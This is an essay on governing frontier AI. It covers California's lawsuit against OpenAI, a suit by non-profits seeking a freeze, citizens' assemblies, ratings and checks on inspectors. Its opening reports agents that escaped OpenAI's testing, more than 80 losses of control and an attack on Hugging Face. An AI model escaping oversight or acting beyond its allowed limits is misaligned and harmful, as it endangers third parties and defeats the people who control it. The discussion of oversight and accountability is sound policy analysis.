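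On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over July's attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company misled the public about its monitoring, broke its own policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI's own timeline supports part of this, since a team there saw an agent online in late May.

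Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the incidents may have been trivial, but the public learned of more than 50 additional ones within seven weeks of Bonta's subpoena on 30 September, long before any trial. He says OpenAI otherwise handed over little except public material and redacted messages.

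In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also pointed to its technical reports and stronger safeguards.

The case rests on two old areas of law. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, such as the right to clean water. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices, give up any profits from them, repay money it obtained improperly, and remove the danger. He also wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

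The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which is negligible for OpenAI. If it counted misleading statements to a million customers, the total would be $5 billion. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, after the trial judge counted individual marketing communications.

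An order to change how OpenAI works could matter more than the money. A judge could require the company to isolate its test environments better and report promptly to the state, and could appoint an independent monitor. OpenAI can decline to invite METR back, but it could not dismiss a court's monitor, and defying the order would be contempt of court. The judge is much less likely to limit how fast OpenAI develops AI, because Bonta's complaint is mainly about how the company tests its models and what it told people.

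Nuisance law may not fit. OpenAI could argue that an attack on one company did not harm a whole community, while Bonta will presumably reply that the next attack could hit anyone with an internet connection. California courts have recently let some ambitious nuisance claims go forward. In January 2026, an appeal court declined to grant early review of a decision that let such a claim proceed over a lawful product, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *People of the State of California v. PepsiCo, Inc*. That claim could still fail.

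A final judgment could take years. Litigation against social media companies began in 2022, and in 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was still deciding whether school districts' nuisance claims could continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Santa Clara County sued paint makers in 2000 over lead, and the case ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. At the recent rate of progress, AI models gain 28 points on Epoch's index in two years, so a judge could easily be ruling on safeguards for models that nobody uses any more. A preliminary injunction could come within weeks or months, but Bonta would have to show that the danger is urgent, and OpenAI would say it has already fixed the problem.

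### Suing for a freeze

Citizens' groups have asked a court for much more. On 12 November four non-profits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the non-profits consider recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence unlawful under the same Unfair Competition Law.

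Unlike Bonta, the non-profits would have to show that they lost money or property through the unfair practice, as private plaintiffs have had to do since 2004. They may be able to meet this requirement, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that staff time an organisation spends responding to the practice can sometimes count. They would then be asking one judge to settle a question that Congress has avoided, and most judges would probably refuse.

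The suit could also have the unwelcome effect of discouraging executives from warning about catastrophe. The plaintiffs rely heavily on executives' own warnings, so company lawyers now have a reason to advise against giving them.

People who can't easily sue a developer themselves can lobby an official with the power to do so. In 2025 more than 50 organisations petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta to halt OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company and protect up to $300 billion in charitable assets, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. That October he let the restructuring go ahead on the condition that the non-profit keep control and its safety committee keep the power to halt a release. The petitioners didn't get everything they wanted, and others were also pressing OpenAI, but the conditions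 came far sooner than a court judgment would have.

### Citizens' assemblies and independent ratings

In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose ordinary people by lottery so that the group resembles the population. Members hear from experts who disagree, discuss the question over several weekends and make recommendations. An assembly suits questions about the pace of AI development better than a poll does, because members can consider the drawbacks of a slowdown, such as later medical treatments. Its influence depends on what the government has promised to do with its advice. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. The government held a referendum the following year, and voters approved the change.

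Public consultations on AI have had much less backing. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a US non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. Participants voted online on proposed rules and could add their own. They cast more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a written set of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people.

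Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's constitution and found it less biased than a comparison model and about equally capable. It did not adopt the whole document for its products, but in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, to the rules for Claude 3. The participants changed a product within months, which is more than many consultations achieve. But Anthropic chose the question and decided which answers to use, and it did not ask how fast AI should advance. A government that held an assembly on that question could at least promise beforehand to answer every recommendation publicly by a fixed date.

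Ratings are quicker and need nobody's permission. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published grades for seven developers. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than today's. Companies can dismiss these grades as a campaigner's opinion, since the institute organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI systems.

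Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose, offers some evidence that ratings affect behaviour. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers asked companies for more information. It fell back to about 40 in 2025, though the criteria had changed. Companies seem willing to disclose more when they have little to lose by it, and they don't necessarily continue.

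Raters mostly see only what companies publish, so an honest company that reports its failures may look worse than a secretive one. Raters could reduce this problem by grading how quickly each company discloses incidents. A company would get credit for reporting bad news promptly, and OpenAI would be marked down for taking 11 months to disclose one of its incidents. Raters should also refuse money from the companies they grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

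### Who would check the inspectors

Any inspectorate strong enough to enforce a limit could also abuse its position. Inspectors with the powers AI Frontiers proposes, such as questioning staff and examining research projects, would learn the industry's most valuable secrets. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in a 2023 essay that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to build them.

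Critics complain that large developers want rules to protect themselves. The serious part of this complaint is that these developers can afford licences and compliance staff that a small rival can't. Regulators might also come to depend on large developers for expertise and recruits. But very few organisations already control frontier AI, and leaving it unchecked would not spread that control more widely.

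The danger of surveillance grows over time. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a model that takes 290,000 H100 chips to train today would need about 400 after six years and 44 after eight. To keep that capability out of reach permanently, inspectors would have to search university laboratories and ordinary offices. Checking how people use models is even more intrusive, because a person or program has to read their conversations.

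An inspectorate could also end up working for one government. In 1999, reports revealed that American intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. By then the inspectors had left Iraq, and the UN had to replace their organisation. China would remember this if Washington offered it inspectors from an agency that American officials dominated.

The usual safeguards are open reporting, judicial review, divided authority and expiry dates. Under open reporting, inspectors would publish how many sites they visited, what kinds of data they took and how often their accusations proved wrong, though they could delay publishing sensitive details. These reports would show whether inspectors were picking on small companies, but would not expose abuses that inspectors left out.

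Judicial review lets a court stop inspectors who exceed their powers. Large companies will use it. In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, xAI asked a federal judge to restrain Bonta in a dispute over a law on disclosing training data. Ordinary users are in a much weaker position. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to secret surveillance because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was watching them. The court that approves American intelligence surveillance usually heard only the government's side, and it refused 11 of more than 33,000 requests between 1979 and 2012. Any court that approves AI inspections should therefore also hear from a lawyer who argues against the inspection.

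Under divided authority, one body would set the limit, another would inspect and a third would decide on penalties, each with members from rival countries. This would make it much harder for a single government to misuse the system. Decisions would be slower, so the limit would need a wider safety margin.

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a power, but they often just renew it. Congress extended one major surveillance law in 2012, 2018 and 2024, but let some other surveillance powers lapse in 2020. Expiry can also remove a check that both sides still need, as when New START expired without a replacement. Negotiators could set short expiry dates for the most intrusive powers, such as searching staff messages, and let the basic declarations of chips and data centres continue.

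Together these safeguards answer the objection fairly well as long as inspectors deal only with a few developers and several hundred large data centres, whose owners know when inspectors have visited and can afford to go to court. The safeguards would be much weaker if inspectors had to search thousands of small sites or read private conversations, because most of the people affected would never find out. They depend on independent judges and a free press, so they would protect Americans much better than Chinese citizens. Governments should therefore prefer limits that inspectors can check at large sites, and let a compute limit lapse once enforcing it would mean searching small ones.
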